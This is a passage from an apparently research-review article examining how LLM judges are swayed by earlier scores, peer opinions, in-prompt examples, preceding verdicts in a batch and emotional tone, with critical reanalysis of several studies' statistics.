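Every label in these tests was wrong by design, so the results measure the harm from a wrong earlier label but not the net effect of showing labels in practice. Across the two groups, GPT-4.1 without metadata was right on 48 + 167 = 215 of the 441 samples (48.8%), no better than the classifier it was supposed to check. In real use, about half of the labels would have been correct. Those might have fixed some of the 52 errors GPT-4.1 made by itself in the second group, but nobody tested this. With the wrong labels, GPT-4.1 made 23 fewer corrections in the first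 group, so showing the real labels would break even if the correct ones fixed 23 of those 52 errors.

### Is it leakage?

The prior scores were random, so any shift they caused is leakage in the causal sense. Still, a judge that took them for a colleague's honest scores had reason to give them some weight. If the two graders were equally reliable and their errors were independent, the best estimate would weight their scores equally. Under the averaging model, GPT-4.1's weight on the earlier score is about a quarter, which is not obviously too much.

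However, the prompt also identified the answer as a revision without specifying which version the prior score was for, so the score could belong to an earlier draft. A low score for a draft the writer has since fixed is poor evidence about the new text, especially when the judge can read the new text.

Showing a judge an earlier score can defeat the purpose of asking again, even if the judge uses the score reasonably. Agreement between two graders is much weaker evidence that they are right if the second copied from the first. An evaluator who wants a second opinion should therefore keep the first one out of the prompt. In the paper's test on the summarization task, neither step-by-step reasoning nor a warning to ignore the metadata reduced the shift.

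### Six opinions beside the answer

If the answer is already fixed, an earlier score can influence only the judge. Opinions from other models or people can also influence the answer if the answering model reads them first, so when ratings fall after a group discussion, the answers may have become worse or the judge may have reacted to the discussion.

*The Judge is Part of the Experiment* separates the two. A model answered a question, read the views of six simulated people, and answered again. The six people either all gave the correct answer, all gave the same wrong answer, or split evenly. Judges rated the second answer on a scale of 1 to 5 twice, once with the six opinions visible and once without them. The study used 500 questions from each of three benchmarks.

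The opinions clearly changed the answers. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, the researchers used a separate classifier to estimate how likely each answer was to endorse the chosen wrong claim. The average likelihood was 14.2% when the model simply answered again, 9.0% after six correct opinions and 32.6% after six wrong ones. When one of the people with the wrong opinion had a title such as "team leader", the average was 39.7%, compared with 25.5% without a title.

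The researchers measured the judges' reactions with a statistical model in which each rating depends on a hidden score. Seeing the six opinions raises that score by $\gamma$ if all six are correct, lowers it by $\gamma$ if all six are wrong, and leaves it unchanged if they are split. For Mistral-7B on TruthfulQA, $\gamma$ was +0.637, so six correct opinions multiplied the odds of a rating above any given level by about $e^{0.637} \approx 1.9$, and six wrong ones divided those odds by the same factor.

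Most of the other judges moved in the opposite direction. $\gamma$ was −0.327 for Gemma-2-9B, −0.237 for Llama-3.1-8B, −0.172 for GPT-5.4-mini and −0.096 for GPT-4o, though the two GPT figures come from separate fits, so their sizes are not strictly comparable with the rest. For Qwen2.5-7B, $\gamma$ was close to zero on this benchmark but clearly positive on the other two, so a judge's reaction on one set of questions may not carry over to another.

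The harm from wrong opinions would look larger with Mistral as an informed judge than under blind grading, and smaller with Gemma as the informed judge. Averaging the two could make the judges seem unaffected even though both judges' scores had shifted.

$\gamma$ doesn't show that Mistral conforms to other judges' opinions or that Gemma goes against them, because it doesn't account for whether the answer agrees with the six opinions. A judge that rewards agreement would rate a wrong answer higher if it matched six wrong opinions, which would lower $\gamma$. Contrast could also lower $\gamma$, if a decent answer looked better beside six bad ones. The statistical model also has no term for a judge that becomes harsher whenever it sees any discussion.

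The opinions may also have been relevant to the grading. The judges had no answer key. When the researchers tested them on answers of known quality, they rated correct answers 3.91 on average and wrong ones 2.32 without a key, compared with 4.90 and 1.60 with one. Six people stating the correct answer can serve as a rough key, so some of Mistral's higher ratings may reflect better grading. To find out, the researchers would have to compare the informed and blind ratings with the true quality of the same answers. Even so, the same answers and opinions shifted the judges' ratings in opposite directions, which is a problem for anyone comparing published results.

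### Scored examples in the prompt

Developers often add scored examples to a prompt to teach the judge the scale. Li and colleagues added one to their financial assistant's prompt, and it shifted the scores of unrelated answers, but they gave no numbers for this. Their experiments instead measured the effect of showing the judge a scored reference answer to the same question.

Adding a reference answer labelled as a 5 changed between 35% and 49% of the scores, depending on the judge and benchmark. About 46% of GPT-4o's scores changed, roughly twice the 23–24% that changed on the same benchmarks when the researchers reversed the order of the rubric. But a good answer to the same question is relevant information, and adding it brought most judges' scores closer to human scores. References labelled 1 to 4 are more worrying, because DeepSeek-V3 and two Qwen models tended to give scores close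 to the reference's label.

*Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi, 2026) comes closer to a clean test. A Llama-3.1-8B judge accepted or rejected 200 fixed answers to video questions from each of two benchmarks. Its prompt contained four examples with verdicts, and the researchers varied how many were acceptances. The table compares the judge's acceptance rates with the consensus of two human annotators, whose disagreements were settled by a language model.

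| Examples in the prompt | NExT-QA | MSVD-QA |
|---|---|---|
| 1 accepted, 3 rejected | 58.0% | 64.0% |
| 2 accepted, 2 rejected (two sets) | 55.0% and 55.5% | 61.5% and 66.0% |
| 3 accepted, 1 rejected | 86.0% | 83.0% |
| Human consensus | 56.5% | 63.5% |

When most of the examples in the prompt were accepted, the judge wrongly accepted 66 of the NExT-QA answers and wrongly rejected 7. Mostly rejected examples did not cause a matching fall in acceptances. Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the judge already tends to accept answers, so rejections in the prompt must first offset this tendency. They didn't record the probabilities that would test this.

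The jump is large, but it comes from a single set of four examples, which also had a different mix of question types from the others. A second set with three acceptances and the usual mix would show whether the verdicts caused the jump. The researchers also found that acceptance rates were 5 to 7 points higher with one accepted example than with one rejected example. This is weaker evidence, because the model that wrote the answers was also given the example, so the answers themselves could have changed.

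The order of the examples may also matter. Huynh, Guerin and Callwood (2026), in *Automated Multiple Mini Interview (MMI) Scoring*, used Llama models to score interviews for university healthcare courses. Showing the models three examples, one each with a low, medium and high score, improved their agreement with human assessors. With four or more, agreement got worse and the models' scores were heavily biased toward the score of the last example.

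A scored example can also be harmless or slightly helpful when the judge only has to pick the best answer. Lail and Markham (2026), in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, had GPT-5.4 score four responses to each of about 1,750 prompts and measured how often the correct response got the highest score. Adding one scored example raised this rate from 71.7% to between 72.4% and 73.8%, and an example from an unrelated category did about as well as most of the others. When they averaged eight scores per response, the example made no real difference (81.7% against 81.5%).

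This result is compatible with the large shifts found elsewhere. Lail and Markham used the same example for all four responses to a prompt, so if it raised every score by half a point, the winner would stay the same, but many answers could move above a fixed pass mark. In a revision loop, each answer has its own prior score, so the shift can differ between answers. At GPT-4.1's slope on the summarization task, two identical answers with prior scores of 1.0 and 3.9 would end up almost 0.8 points apart, enough to change a ranking as well.

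## Earlier items judged in the same conversation

In the experiments above, the judge received earlier scores and labels in its prompt. A judge that evaluates many items in one conversation writes them itself. For example, when it reaches the eleventh piece of code, its context still contains the previous ten and its verdicts on them.

A judge that has rejected ten pieces of code might reject the eleventh because rejection has become the pattern (assimilation), or it might favor the eleventh because it looks good next to ten bad ones (contrast). The numbers in *AMEL*, a large study of this problem, fit contrast better, although Temkit concludes in the paper that judges mostly shift toward the verdicts in the history.

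### Histories of "yes" and "no"

Temkit wrote 63 test items, 21 in each of three areas, and asked models to answer yes or no on whether code was production-ready, a comment was appropriate or a meal was healthy. Each model judged each item in a fresh context and again after each of 12 kinds of history, which contained 5, 10, 20 or 50 earlier verdicts that were mostly "yes", mostly "no" or evenly split. With ten runs per condition, this takes 63 × 13 × 10 = 8,190 calls per model. Quotas reduced the number for two Gemini models, so the 12 models gave 84,088 responses in total.

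Temkit counted a flip when a model's most common answer after a history differed from its most common answer in a fresh context. This happened in 1,280 of 8,387 comparisons, or 15.3%. The rate was 29% for code, 11% for comments and 6% for meals, perhaps because "production-ready", the standard for code, is vaguer than the standards for comments and meals.

Some of these flips would have happened by chance, and Temkit did not report how often two sets of fresh answers disagree. However, models gave mixed answers in a fresh context on only about 12% of the comparisons. As a rough upper bound, if chance flipped half of the most evenly split cases and a tenth of the less evenly split ones, it would explain less than 4 of the 15.3 points.

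The effect was larger on items the model was unsure of. Cohen's $d$ had a magnitude of 0.36 where the ten fresh answers were most evenly split, compared with 0.15 where all ten agreed. But all ten agreed so often that those items still contributed about 70% of the net shift. Using fresh contexts only for uncertain items would therefore leave most of the shift in place. Xie and Alanwar found a similar pattern when they changed the other items in a batch. Depending on the model and task, decisions flipped on 14–38% of the items a model was unsure of and 6–21% of the items it was sure of.

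Temkit found that five earlier verdicts had about the same effect as fifty, whether they were mostly "yes" or mostly "no", but did not test fewer than five. Llama 3.2 3B was a partial exception when Temkit measured its probabilities instead of its answers. Batch size also made only a modest difference in Xie and Alanwar's experiments, where 9–16% of decisions differed from single-item grading with five items per prompt and 12–23% with fifty. Splitting a long batch into several short ones therefore helps only a little.

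The exact size of Temkit's effect is uncertain because about 7% of the responses contained no clear "yes" or "no". These responses were more common in fresh contexts (9.7%) than after a history (6.3–7.4%). Temkit filled the gaps in the two most extreme ways, neither of which is plausible. The magnitude of the headline $d$, 0.17 in the main analysis, fell to 0.025 when the gaps were filled to minimize the effect and rose to 0.32 when they were filled to maximize it.

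### Which way did the verdicts move?

Temkit's bias score is the change in the probability of $r^*$, the verdict that prevails in the history:

$$BS = P(r^* \mid \text{history}) - P(r^* \mid \text{fresh context}).$$

After a mostly "no" history, $r^*$ is "no", so a positive score means that the judge answered "no" more often than in a fresh context. The average score after these histories was −0.113. By this definition, the judges answered "no" about 11 percentage points less often than in a fresh context, but Temkit interprets the negative score as a push toward "no".

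The code review results show that the definition must be correct. In fresh contexts, GPT-4.1 Nano and Llama 3.2 3B gave "yes" average probabilities of 0.13 and 0.14 on these items. In one experiment, Temkit placed five extra "no" verdicts in a 50-turn history, and the average score for these two models was between −0.36 and −0.39, depending on where the five were placed. A drop of that size is impossible from a "yes" probability of 0.14 but possible from a "no" probability of 0.86.

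Temkit also measured the probability of "yes" directly, and it rose in both models after both kinds of one-sided history. In one case, GPT-4.1 Nano called an angry demand for a refund inappropriate in all ten fresh runs but appropriate in all ten runs after a mostly "no" history. Temkit scored this as −1.00.

| History | Reported score | Change in "yes" answers, by the definition |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly "no" | −0.113 | +11.3 points |
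| Mostly "yes" | +0.053 | +5.3 points |
| Evenly split | −0.101 | probably +10.1 points |

The last row is less certain because an evenly split history has no prevailing verdict. But the scores for the same two models on code were −0.30 and −0.45 after 50 evenly split verdicts, again too large to be decreases in "yes" answers.

On this reading, every kind of history made the judges more lenient. One-sided histories raised "yes" answers by about 8 points on average. This increase seems to come from having earlier verdicts of either kind, since a history of factual questions had a much smaller effect. A history of "no" raised "yes" answers 6 points more than a history of "yes" did, which is a contrast effect.

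The headline score of −0.054 is roughly the average of the three rows, so it mixes changes in "no" with changes in "yes" and measures neither assimilation nor contrast. This doesn't affect the flip rate, which ignores direction, or Temkit's finding that "no" histories moved verdicts about 1.5 times as far as "yes" histories on the same items. Temkit suggests this difference arises because rejection is "stickier" for language models, but that can't be the reason if judges reject less after a run of rejections.

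In the experiment with five extra "no" verdicts, those five may have added nothing, which weakens Temkit's conclusion that any five biased turns are enough. It made no difference whether they came at the start, came at the end or were spread out, but the other 45 turns were evenly split verdicts, which alone had moved these two models by 0.375 on average.

### A correct history can teach the standard

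All the earlier verdicts in Temkit's main experiment were correct, so a judge could legitimately have learned the standard from them. The two models that Temkit examined most closely were very strict about code in fresh contexts. They gave "yes" a probability of 0.13 or 0.14, although a third of the pieces were clearly good by Temkit's labels. Seeing what rejected code looks like might lead such a judge to relax a standard that was too high.

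Temkit's comparison of matching and opposing histories is consistent with this. The average score was +0.055 when the prevailing verdict matched the item's label, so judges moved toward the history, and −0.116 when it opposed the label, so they moved away. On average, the judges moved toward the label both times, because with only two possible answers, moving away from the wrong one means moving toward the right one. Temkit instead treats the first result as assimilation and the second as contrast.

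This doesn't prove they got better at the task. Temkit labelled every ambiguous item "yes" for convenience, so a judge that only became more lenient would also move toward the labels. Outside annotators agreed poorly about which code was good, bad or ambiguous, with a reliability of 0.28 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A test with deliberately wrong verdicts in the history would help, because a judge learning the standard from those verdicts would get worse, while one reacting only to the quality of the earlier code would shift as before.

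Temkit also had three small models judge all 21 items from one area in a single conversation, starting with the clearly good ones and ending with the clearly bad ones. The probability of "no" rose from 0.07 near the start to 1.0 by the fourteenth position, and Temkit suggests that early approvals and later rejections reinforced themselves. But the clearly bad items began at about that position, so a judge that saw each item alone would also have rejected them. If earlier verdicts had influenced later ones, the judges' verdicts should have differed from those they gave in fresh conversations, but the average difference was only −0.015, which is consistent with zero. Opposite errors early and late could still have cancelled out.

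### Thirty proposals in a row

Li and Ding shuffled the items to avoid the problem of sorting. Three judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, each read the same 30 research proposals in 200 random orders and accepted or rejected them one after another, giving 6,000 verdicts per judge. The histories contained the judge's own verdicts, whereas Temkit had written them in advance.

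The design also shows that the influence is not legitimate. A review panel may want to judge each proposal against the others, but here only the order of the proposals changed. Because the order was random, a judge had no good reason to treat a proposal differently when the one before it did well.

Gemini's acceptance rate was 6.4 points lower after an acceptance than after a rejection. Part of that gap would appear even if the previous verdict had no influence. A proposal the judge has just accepted was probably one of the better ones, so the other 29 are slightly worse on average. If Gemini's verdict on each proposal never varied, it would accept about 20.6 of the 30. It would then accept 19.6 of the other 29 after an acceptance (67.6%) and 20.6 of 29 after a rejection (71.0%). This 3.4-point gap is the largest this mechanism can produce, and it falls just outside the interval around the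 observed gap, 3.9 to 8.9 points.

To separate the influences, Li and Ding fit a statistical model to the verdicts:

$$P(\text{accept}) = \sigma(\theta + \beta Y_{\text{prev}} + \gamma F + u), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

$\theta$ is the proposal's quality as the judge perceives it. $Y_{\text{prev}}$ is 1 if the judge accepted the previous proposal and 0 otherwise, so a negative $\beta$ means that accepting one proposal makes the judge less likely to accept the next. $F$ is 1 for the first proposal in a batch, which has no predecessor, and $\gamma$ is the effect of being first. The last term, $u$, makes the judge stricter or more lenient throughout a batch. The function $\sigma$ turns the sum into a probability.

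Because $\sigma$ is steep in the middle and flat at the ends, the same $\beta$ matters much more for a borderline proposal than for a very good one. Take $\beta = -0.3$. A proposal with $\theta = 0$ has a 50% chance after a rejection and $\sigma(-0.3) \approx 43\%$ after an acceptance. One with $\theta = 3$ goes from 95% to 94%. The fitted effects for two of the judges are larger:

| Effect of the previous acceptance | Borderline proposal ($\theta = 0$) | Strong proposal ($\theta = 3$) |
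|---|---|---|
| Illustration, $\beta = -0.3$ | 50% → 43% | 95% → 94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, $\beta = -0.529$ | 50% → 37% | 95% → 92% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, $\beta = -1.055$ | 50% → 26% | 95% → 87% |

These figures leave out the other terms. A borderline proposal can lose 13 points with Gemini even though the average gap is only 6.4, partly because many proposals are not borderline. Variation between batches also hides some of the effect, because in a lenient batch both the previous proposal and the next one are more likely to be accepted, which makes it look as if one acceptance raises the chance of another.

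All three judges were less likely to accept a proposal if they had accepted the previous one. For Gemini, only the immediately preceding verdict had an effect. For Claude, the verdicts two and three places back also had an effect, with coefficients of −0.380 and −0.311. After three acceptances in a row, Claude's chance of accepting a borderline proposal would fall from 50% to about 15%.

The first position also mattered, but differently for each judge. Gemini's $\gamma$ was −0.528, so it treated the first proposal almost exactly as if it followed an acceptance. Claude's was +1.879. Li and Ding used the fitted values to simulate batches of six equally good proposals. In these simulations, Claude accepted 91% of first proposals and 42% of second proposals, while Gemini accepted 66% and 70%.

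The variation between batches was large too. For GPT-5.4-mini, $u$ had a standard deviation of about 1.08, so a batch one standard deviation stricter than usual would cut a borderline proposal's chance from 50% to 25%. All the batches contained the same proposals, so differences in content can't explain the variation.

The equation predicts well, though Li and Ding do not treat it as a description of how the judges work. They kept the fitted values fixed, collected 100 new batches and checked how often an acceptance or a rejection followed each earlier verdict, up to three places back. Of 36 such frequencies, 34 fell within the 95% prediction intervals.

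The equation doesn't show why accepting one proposal hurts the next. The next proposal may look worse in comparison with a good one, or the judge may avoid long runs of the same verdict, as people do when they make decisions in sequence. The two explanations predict nearly the same data, because $Y_{\text{prev}}$ records only the previous verdict and the judge mostly accepts good proposals.

### Good neighbours and stricter scores

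Search engine researchers had seen contrast effects in people before they looked for them in language models. Scholer and colleagues found that human assessors gave documents higher relevance scores after starting with poor ones. This is called threshold priming, because the early documents seem to set the threshold for the later ones.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased*, tested whether earlier passages affect the scores of later ones, using GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two Llama 2 models. The models scored passages from 0 to 3 for how well they answered a search query, such as how long a flea's life cycle lasts. Each batch ended with four or eight passages that human assessors had given a 2. The four or eight passages before them had all received a 0 from the assessors in one version of the batch, and a 3 in the other. The final passages were the same in both versions,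 so their scores should have been the same too.

With four passages in each part, all four models scored the final passages lower after excellent passages than after irrelevant ones. This held for eight or nine of the ten queries, depending on the model. The pattern also held in longer batches for the two GPT models and the smaller Llama. The larger Llama showed no clear difference when four passages were followed by eight. When eight were followed by eight, it gave slightly higher scores after the excellent passages, though the result was barely significant ($p = 0.049$).

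Chen and colleagues did not test the final passages alone, so their experiment can't show whether excellent earlier passages lowered the final passages' scores, irrelevant ones raised them, or both. It also can't separate the effect of the earlier passages from the effect of the scores the model had just written for them.

These models are now old. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025) repeated the procedure with GPT-3.5 Turbo and two Llama 3 models on 49 queries, mainly to test a remedy, which was to instruct the judge to act like a person with a certain personality, such as very agreeable or not at all neurotic. High agreeableness narrowed the gap between the two versions in all eight set-ups for both Llama models, but in none for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Low neuroticism narrowed it in six of the eight for each model.

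These results give an evaluator little to use. Counting wins doesn't show how much the gap narrowed, and a useless instruction would win about four times out of eight by chance. For the smaller Llama, high neuroticism won eight times and low neuroticism six, so the trait itself may not have mattered. The measure also doesn't account for whether the scores were right, since a judge that gave every passage a 2 would have no gap.

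A more recent experiment suggests that contrast also affects real workloads. Researchers who write systematic reviews sort hundreds or thousands of papers by relevance. In *Class Imbalance and Batch Effects in LLM-Based Screening for Systematic Reviews*, Hida, Ribeiro and Hida (2026) had two models do this for five software engineering reviews, first one paper at a time and then in random batches of 20. Batching changed between 5.6% and 26.7% of Llama 3.3 70B's decisions, depending on the review, and between 1.3% and 14.0% of GPT-5-mini's.

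The table shows how the share of papers that each model included changed when it read them in batches. Whether the share rose or fell depended on how many relevant papers there were.

| Relevant papers in the review | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| 2.9% | +7.8 points | −0.7 |
| 3.5% | +4.3 | +0.6 |
| 10.5% | +3.5 | −0.3 |
| 17.4% | +10.5 | +6.0 |
| 53.0% | −25.3 | −11.0 |

A contrast effect would produce this broad pattern. In a review with 3% relevant papers, most batches of 20 contain one relevant paper or none, so a doubtful paper looks good by comparison. It looks worse in a review where half of the papers are relevant, because a typical batch contains about ten relevant ones. But the trend doesn't hold within the first four rows, and the last row is a single review.

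Hida and colleagues suggest that the models may instead tend to include a moderate share of items in every batch. If Llama did this because the prompt lacked the true share, adding it should have helped. But when they added a sentence with the correct percentage to the batched prompt, none of Llama's 6,642 decisions changed.

Overall performance did not reliably reflect changes in decisions about individual papers. In the review where 3.5% of papers were relevant, batching raised Llama's F2 score, which mainly rewards finding relevant papers, from 0.37 to 0.46, but it corrected only 29 decisions and made 85 correct ones wrong.

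### When assimilation wins and when contrast does

Xie and Alanwar tested whether the texts or the verdicts of earlier items influence later decisions. They stopped a model just before it wrote the verdict on a chosen item, replaced either the earlier verdicts or the earlier texts with those from a different batch, and read off the new probabilities. On harmful comments and school answers, replacing the verdicts changed 7–23% of decisions, and replacing the texts changed 9–26%.

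Earlier items can therefore affect later judgments by both routes, at least in the five small models that were edited. The figures don't show the direction of the changes, and some of the changes may come from the editing itself, because verdicts that didn't match their texts left the models less certain.

The refund experiments by Yao and colleagues showed both assimilation to the decisions recorded for past cases and contrast with the facts of those cases. Assimilation was the larger effect, at 41.7 points against 26.2, but the past cases differed from the request in only a few details.

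Items in a batch are rarely near-copies of each other. When Yao and colleagues used past cases written for a different request under the same policy, the effect of the recorded decisions dropped to 9.0 points, with an interval from 0.0 to 16.5, while the effect of the facts was still −22.3. If the two effects add up, correctly decided near-copies pull the next verdict toward their own by about 15 points, whereas correctly decided cases about a different request push it away by about 13.

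In another experiment, without retrieved cases, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash itself decided three clear-cut requests and then a borderline one in the same conversation. It approved the borderline request 9.4 percentage points less often after three approvals than after three denials. The interval for this difference, −26.8 to +5.4, includes zero, so this experiment alone shows little, but the estimate is close to what the sum predicts.

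It also resembles the other results. Gemini's acceptance rate was 6.4 points lower after an acceptance, and Temkit's judges, on the corrected reading, answered "yes" 6 points less often after "yes" histories than after "no" histories. The tasks are so different that the similar size is probably a coincidence, but the shared direction is more convincing. Contrast seems to be the usual result when a judge works through a series of different items.

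Assimilation appears when the earlier verdicts are more informative about the current item, as with a past decision on a near-copy or an earlier score for the same answer. Worked examples a developer puts in the prompt may also be informative, since the judge has reason to treat them as instructions. In Ahmad and colleagues' experiment, the judge accepted many more items when most of the examples in the prompt had been accepted.

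Contrast also appeared in the human experiments, when people rated their housing after sitting in the unpleasant laboratory. Based on that result, one would expect contrast within a batch too, because earlier items are easy to compare with the next one.

There are exceptions, such as the larger Llama 2 model in long batches. An evaluator can't correct for contrast by adding a fixed number of points, because the size of the effect varies with the judge and the task. Claude Haiku 4.5's preference for the first proposal was stronger than its reaction to the previous verdict. On star ratings for reviews, which were easy for the models in Xie and Alanwar's study, a new random batch changed only 2.9–3.9% of decisions.

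Larger models may be somewhat less affected. New batches changed 6–15% of decisions on comments and school answers in models with 14 to 32 billion parameters, compared with 11–22% in models with 4 to 9 billion. Developers have since released stronger models than any in these experiments. The most recent models tested, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, still showed contrast with the facts of past cases, by 26 and 21 points respectively, on requests chosen because DeepSeek found them borderline.

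## Emotional tone and stated stakes around the item

The histories in the previous section contained items and verdicts but little emotion. In ordinary use, someone might complain angrily about a landlord, then paste in two essays and ask the same model to grade them. The complaint has leaked into the evaluation if it lowers both grades.

Psychologists call an emotion integral to a judgment if the thing being judged causes it, and incidental if something else does. For someone grading an essay, annoyance at the essay's rudeness is integral and annoyance at a landlord is incidental. An assessor can have good reasons to use integral emotion, so experiments need incidental emotion to test for leakage. The human mood experiments used it, but most of the experiments on language models did not.

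For a model, the distinction depends on where the emotional text appears and what it is about, so it applies whether or not the model feels anything.

### Emotion inside the item

Ye and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo rewrite correct answers to maths and science questions in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone, and found that judges tended to reject the emotional versions. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) repeated the test with newer judges, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. Answer order hardly affects these judges any more, but they react to emotional tone as strongly as the 2024 models did. The study also covered typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text. When the better answer had an emotional tone, the accuracy of a typical typed decision model fell from 99% to 42%.

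The emotion here is integral, meaning that it is part of the answer being judged. A maths solution written in a fearful tone may really be worse, and the rewriting may also have made it less clear. Some rewrites changed the verdicts of almost every LLM judge, while others changed almost none. Damage to particular answers would explain this pattern at least as well as a general bias against emotion.

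In *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, Saim and Jiang (2026) added emotions to descriptions of acts and had seven models rate how acceptable each act was, from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable). The main analysis used 4,678 disputed situations from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. GPT-5.1 wrote two more versions of each situation, one with a positive emotion and one with a negative emotion. For example, a parent cuts a teenage daughter off from the internet, feeling relief in one version and sadness in the other.

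A second dataset had 1,008 claims about what someone deserves, in groups of four near-identical sentences, two reasonable and two unreasonable. Saim and Jiang counted a reversal when adding an emotion switched which pair had the higher average rating.

| | Shift with positive emotion | Shift with negative emotion | Reversals (positive / negative) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | +1.21 | −1.15 | 18% / 19% |
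| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.92 | −0.52 | 11% / 20% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +0.79 | +0.12 | 14% / 16% |
| Qwen-3-30B | +0.64 | +0.15 | 3% / 4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +0.47 | −0.45 | 7% / 7% |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.12 | −0.24 | 4% / 3% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | −0.12 | −0.17 | 3% / 4% |
| Four human annotators | +0.20 | +0.25 | not tested |

Smaller models' ratings shifted more. Valence doesn't fully explain the shifts, because relief, a positive emotion, tended to lower ratings, while remorse, a negative one, raised them. Only two models had positive shifts with negative emotion, and both shifts become negative when remorse is excluded. Qwen-3-30B's changes from +0.15 to −0.38 and GPT-OSS-20B's from +0.12 to −0.04.

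Saim and Jiang suggest that relief implies the narrator expected trouble, while remorse shows that the narrator recognizes having done wrong. If so, the models reasonably used the emotion as evidence about the act. All four human annotators also gave higher ratings when the narrator felt remorse. Some versions stated a motive by saying the narrator acted "out of" an emotion. Saim and Jiang describe the emotions as not directly tied to the act, but they are integral to grading it.

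The shifts may also be larger than they would be in normal use. The rating prompt showed a model all three versions together and included an instruction to consider how much the added emotions changed acceptability. A model that saw only one version would have less reason to look for a difference.

The human comparison is also limited, because it rests on four annotators. Each rated the three versions of 100 situations, and their individual shifts for negative emotion ranged from −0.26 to +0.85. Treating the four as a random sample gives a 95% interval of roughly −0.5 to +1.0 for negative emotion and −0.2 to +0.6 for positive emotion. The annotators therefore differ from the smaller models, but not clearly from Llama-3.3-70B, GPT-5.1 or Gemini-3-Flash.

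### An emotional sentence before the question

In *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) put a short first-person sentence before each question without changing the question. GPT-4o wrote the sentences for each of six emotions, and the models answered questions from six standard benchmarks, on subjects including maths, medicine and social situations.

Most changes in accuracy were close to zero. On the maths benchmark GSM8K, DeepSeek, Llama 3.3 and Qwen3 stayed within half a percentage point of their accuracy without the emotional sentence, whatever the emotion. GPT-OSS's accuracy fell by up to 1.8 points, with the largest drop for anger. Paraphrasing the question lowered accuracy much more, by between 1.3 and 7.8 points. The results varied most on SocialIQA, a benchmark of questions about people's motives and reactions, but no emotion consistently raised or lowered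 accuracy.

The instructions to GPT-4o said that the emotion in these sentences should reflect the person's feeling toward the assistant solving the problem, and one example expresses disbelief at "even discussing this nonsense". The sentences are still irrelevant context, because a user's irritation does not change the correct answer to a maths question. A follow-up test on medical questions came closer to incidental emotion, with sentences such as "I am extremely sad" that express a feeling without directing it at anything. Accuracy again barely changed.

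This is only mildly reassuring for an LLM judge. Multiple-choice accuracy measures whether the model can still find the answer, but not whether it grades more harshly or leniently. An emotional sentence could lower every grade by half a point without making the model worse at answering medical questions.

Other experiments on tone vary more than the tone. *ChatGPT Reads Your Tone and Responds Accordingly — Until It Doesn't* (Bardol, 2025) includes a question about coffee with a "positive" version, in which the user says that coffee obviously improves concentration, and a "negative" version, in which the user calls this dubious. Any difference between the answers could be sycophancy toward the user's stated opinion.

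### Prompted fear and injected fear

*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026), which Norbert Schwarz of the weather study co-wrote, compares two ways of inducing emotion in a model. The first is a prompt that asks the model to simulate a feeling, using a persona or a short story. The second leaves the prompt unchanged and adds a vector representing an emotion, such as fear, to the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. The emotion is incidental because its source has nothing to do with the tasks.

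In one task, the model chose between a certain sum $S$ and a gamble that paid $G$ with probability $p$. The expected gain from choosing the gamble is

$$\Delta EV = pG - S.$$

A 10% chance of $100 is worth $10 on average, which is $5 more than a certain $5 ($\Delta EV$ = $5), so a model that maximizes expected money should gamble. Qwen3-4B, the main model in the study, followed this rule almost perfectly when it reasoned before answering. After a prompt about fear, it almost never gambled, however good the odds. It also gambled less after an injection of fear, but it still gambled more when the odds were better, as frightened people do.

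The table compares the two methods with the patterns that Tak and colleagues took from human studies.

| Emotion and task | People | Prompted emotion | Injected emotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear, gambles with known odds | Gamble less | Almost never gambles | Gambles less |
| Fear, gambles that can lose money | Weigh losses more heavily | Rejects every gamble | Demands a larger gain |
| Sadness, gambles with unknown odds | Avoid them less | Avoids them more | Avoids them less |
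| Disgust, moral judgment | Condemn more | Condemns more | Condemns more |
| Anger, stereotyped judgment | Rely on stereotypes more | No reliable effect | No reliable effect |
| Anger, help for welfare recipients | Give less | No consistent effect | Gives more |

On this evidence, injected emotion came closer than prompted emotion to the human pattern on gambles, but its effects were smaller and less reliable. Across all the tasks, prompted emotion moved Qwen3-4B more strongly in the human direction, but often too far. Neither method produced the human pattern for buying and selling prices, where the model behaved unlike people even without added emotion.

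Moral condemnation is the closest of these tasks to grading, and both methods made it harsher. Anger also led the model to assign more severe punishments in legal cases. But a model that acts frightened because a prompt asked it to is following an instruction, not misattributing a feeling. The paper gives the example of a model that avoids the gamble because it infers that the user wants it to show fear.

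An injected vector gives the model no such hint, which makes it more like a mood whose cause goes unnoticed. But ordinary conversations don't contain injected vectors, so applying this result to them would also require showing that an angry message changes activations in a similar way and that the change lasts until the judge reaches the item.

In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, Berg and Kaiser (2026) tested whether such a change can persist. A model first wrote passages about two meaningless places, such as "Zone K7" and "Zone M2", over 12 turns. Berg and Kaiser then had it process the same text again, injecting a positive or negative vector only during the turns about one zone. They stopped the injection before asking the model which zone it wanted to continue in.

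The words were identical in every condition, so any difference had to come from the intermediate results that a model stores for earlier text and reuses later. In five of the seven models, a more positive injection made the model favor the zone more, while random vectors had much smaller effects. An earlier turn can therefore affect a later choice through valence that isn't visible in the text.

The emotion was integral to the choice, though, because it was tied to one of the options. It also seems to have stayed specific to the zone. The effect was about the same size when the passages described another person's visit, and it extended to predictions about what someone who had visited neither zone would choose. If valence stays tied to its object, anger about a landlord might not affect the evaluation of an essay.

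The experiment could not have detected a general mood in any case. Berg and Kaiser measured the model's preference as

$$m = \log p_S - \log p_U,$$

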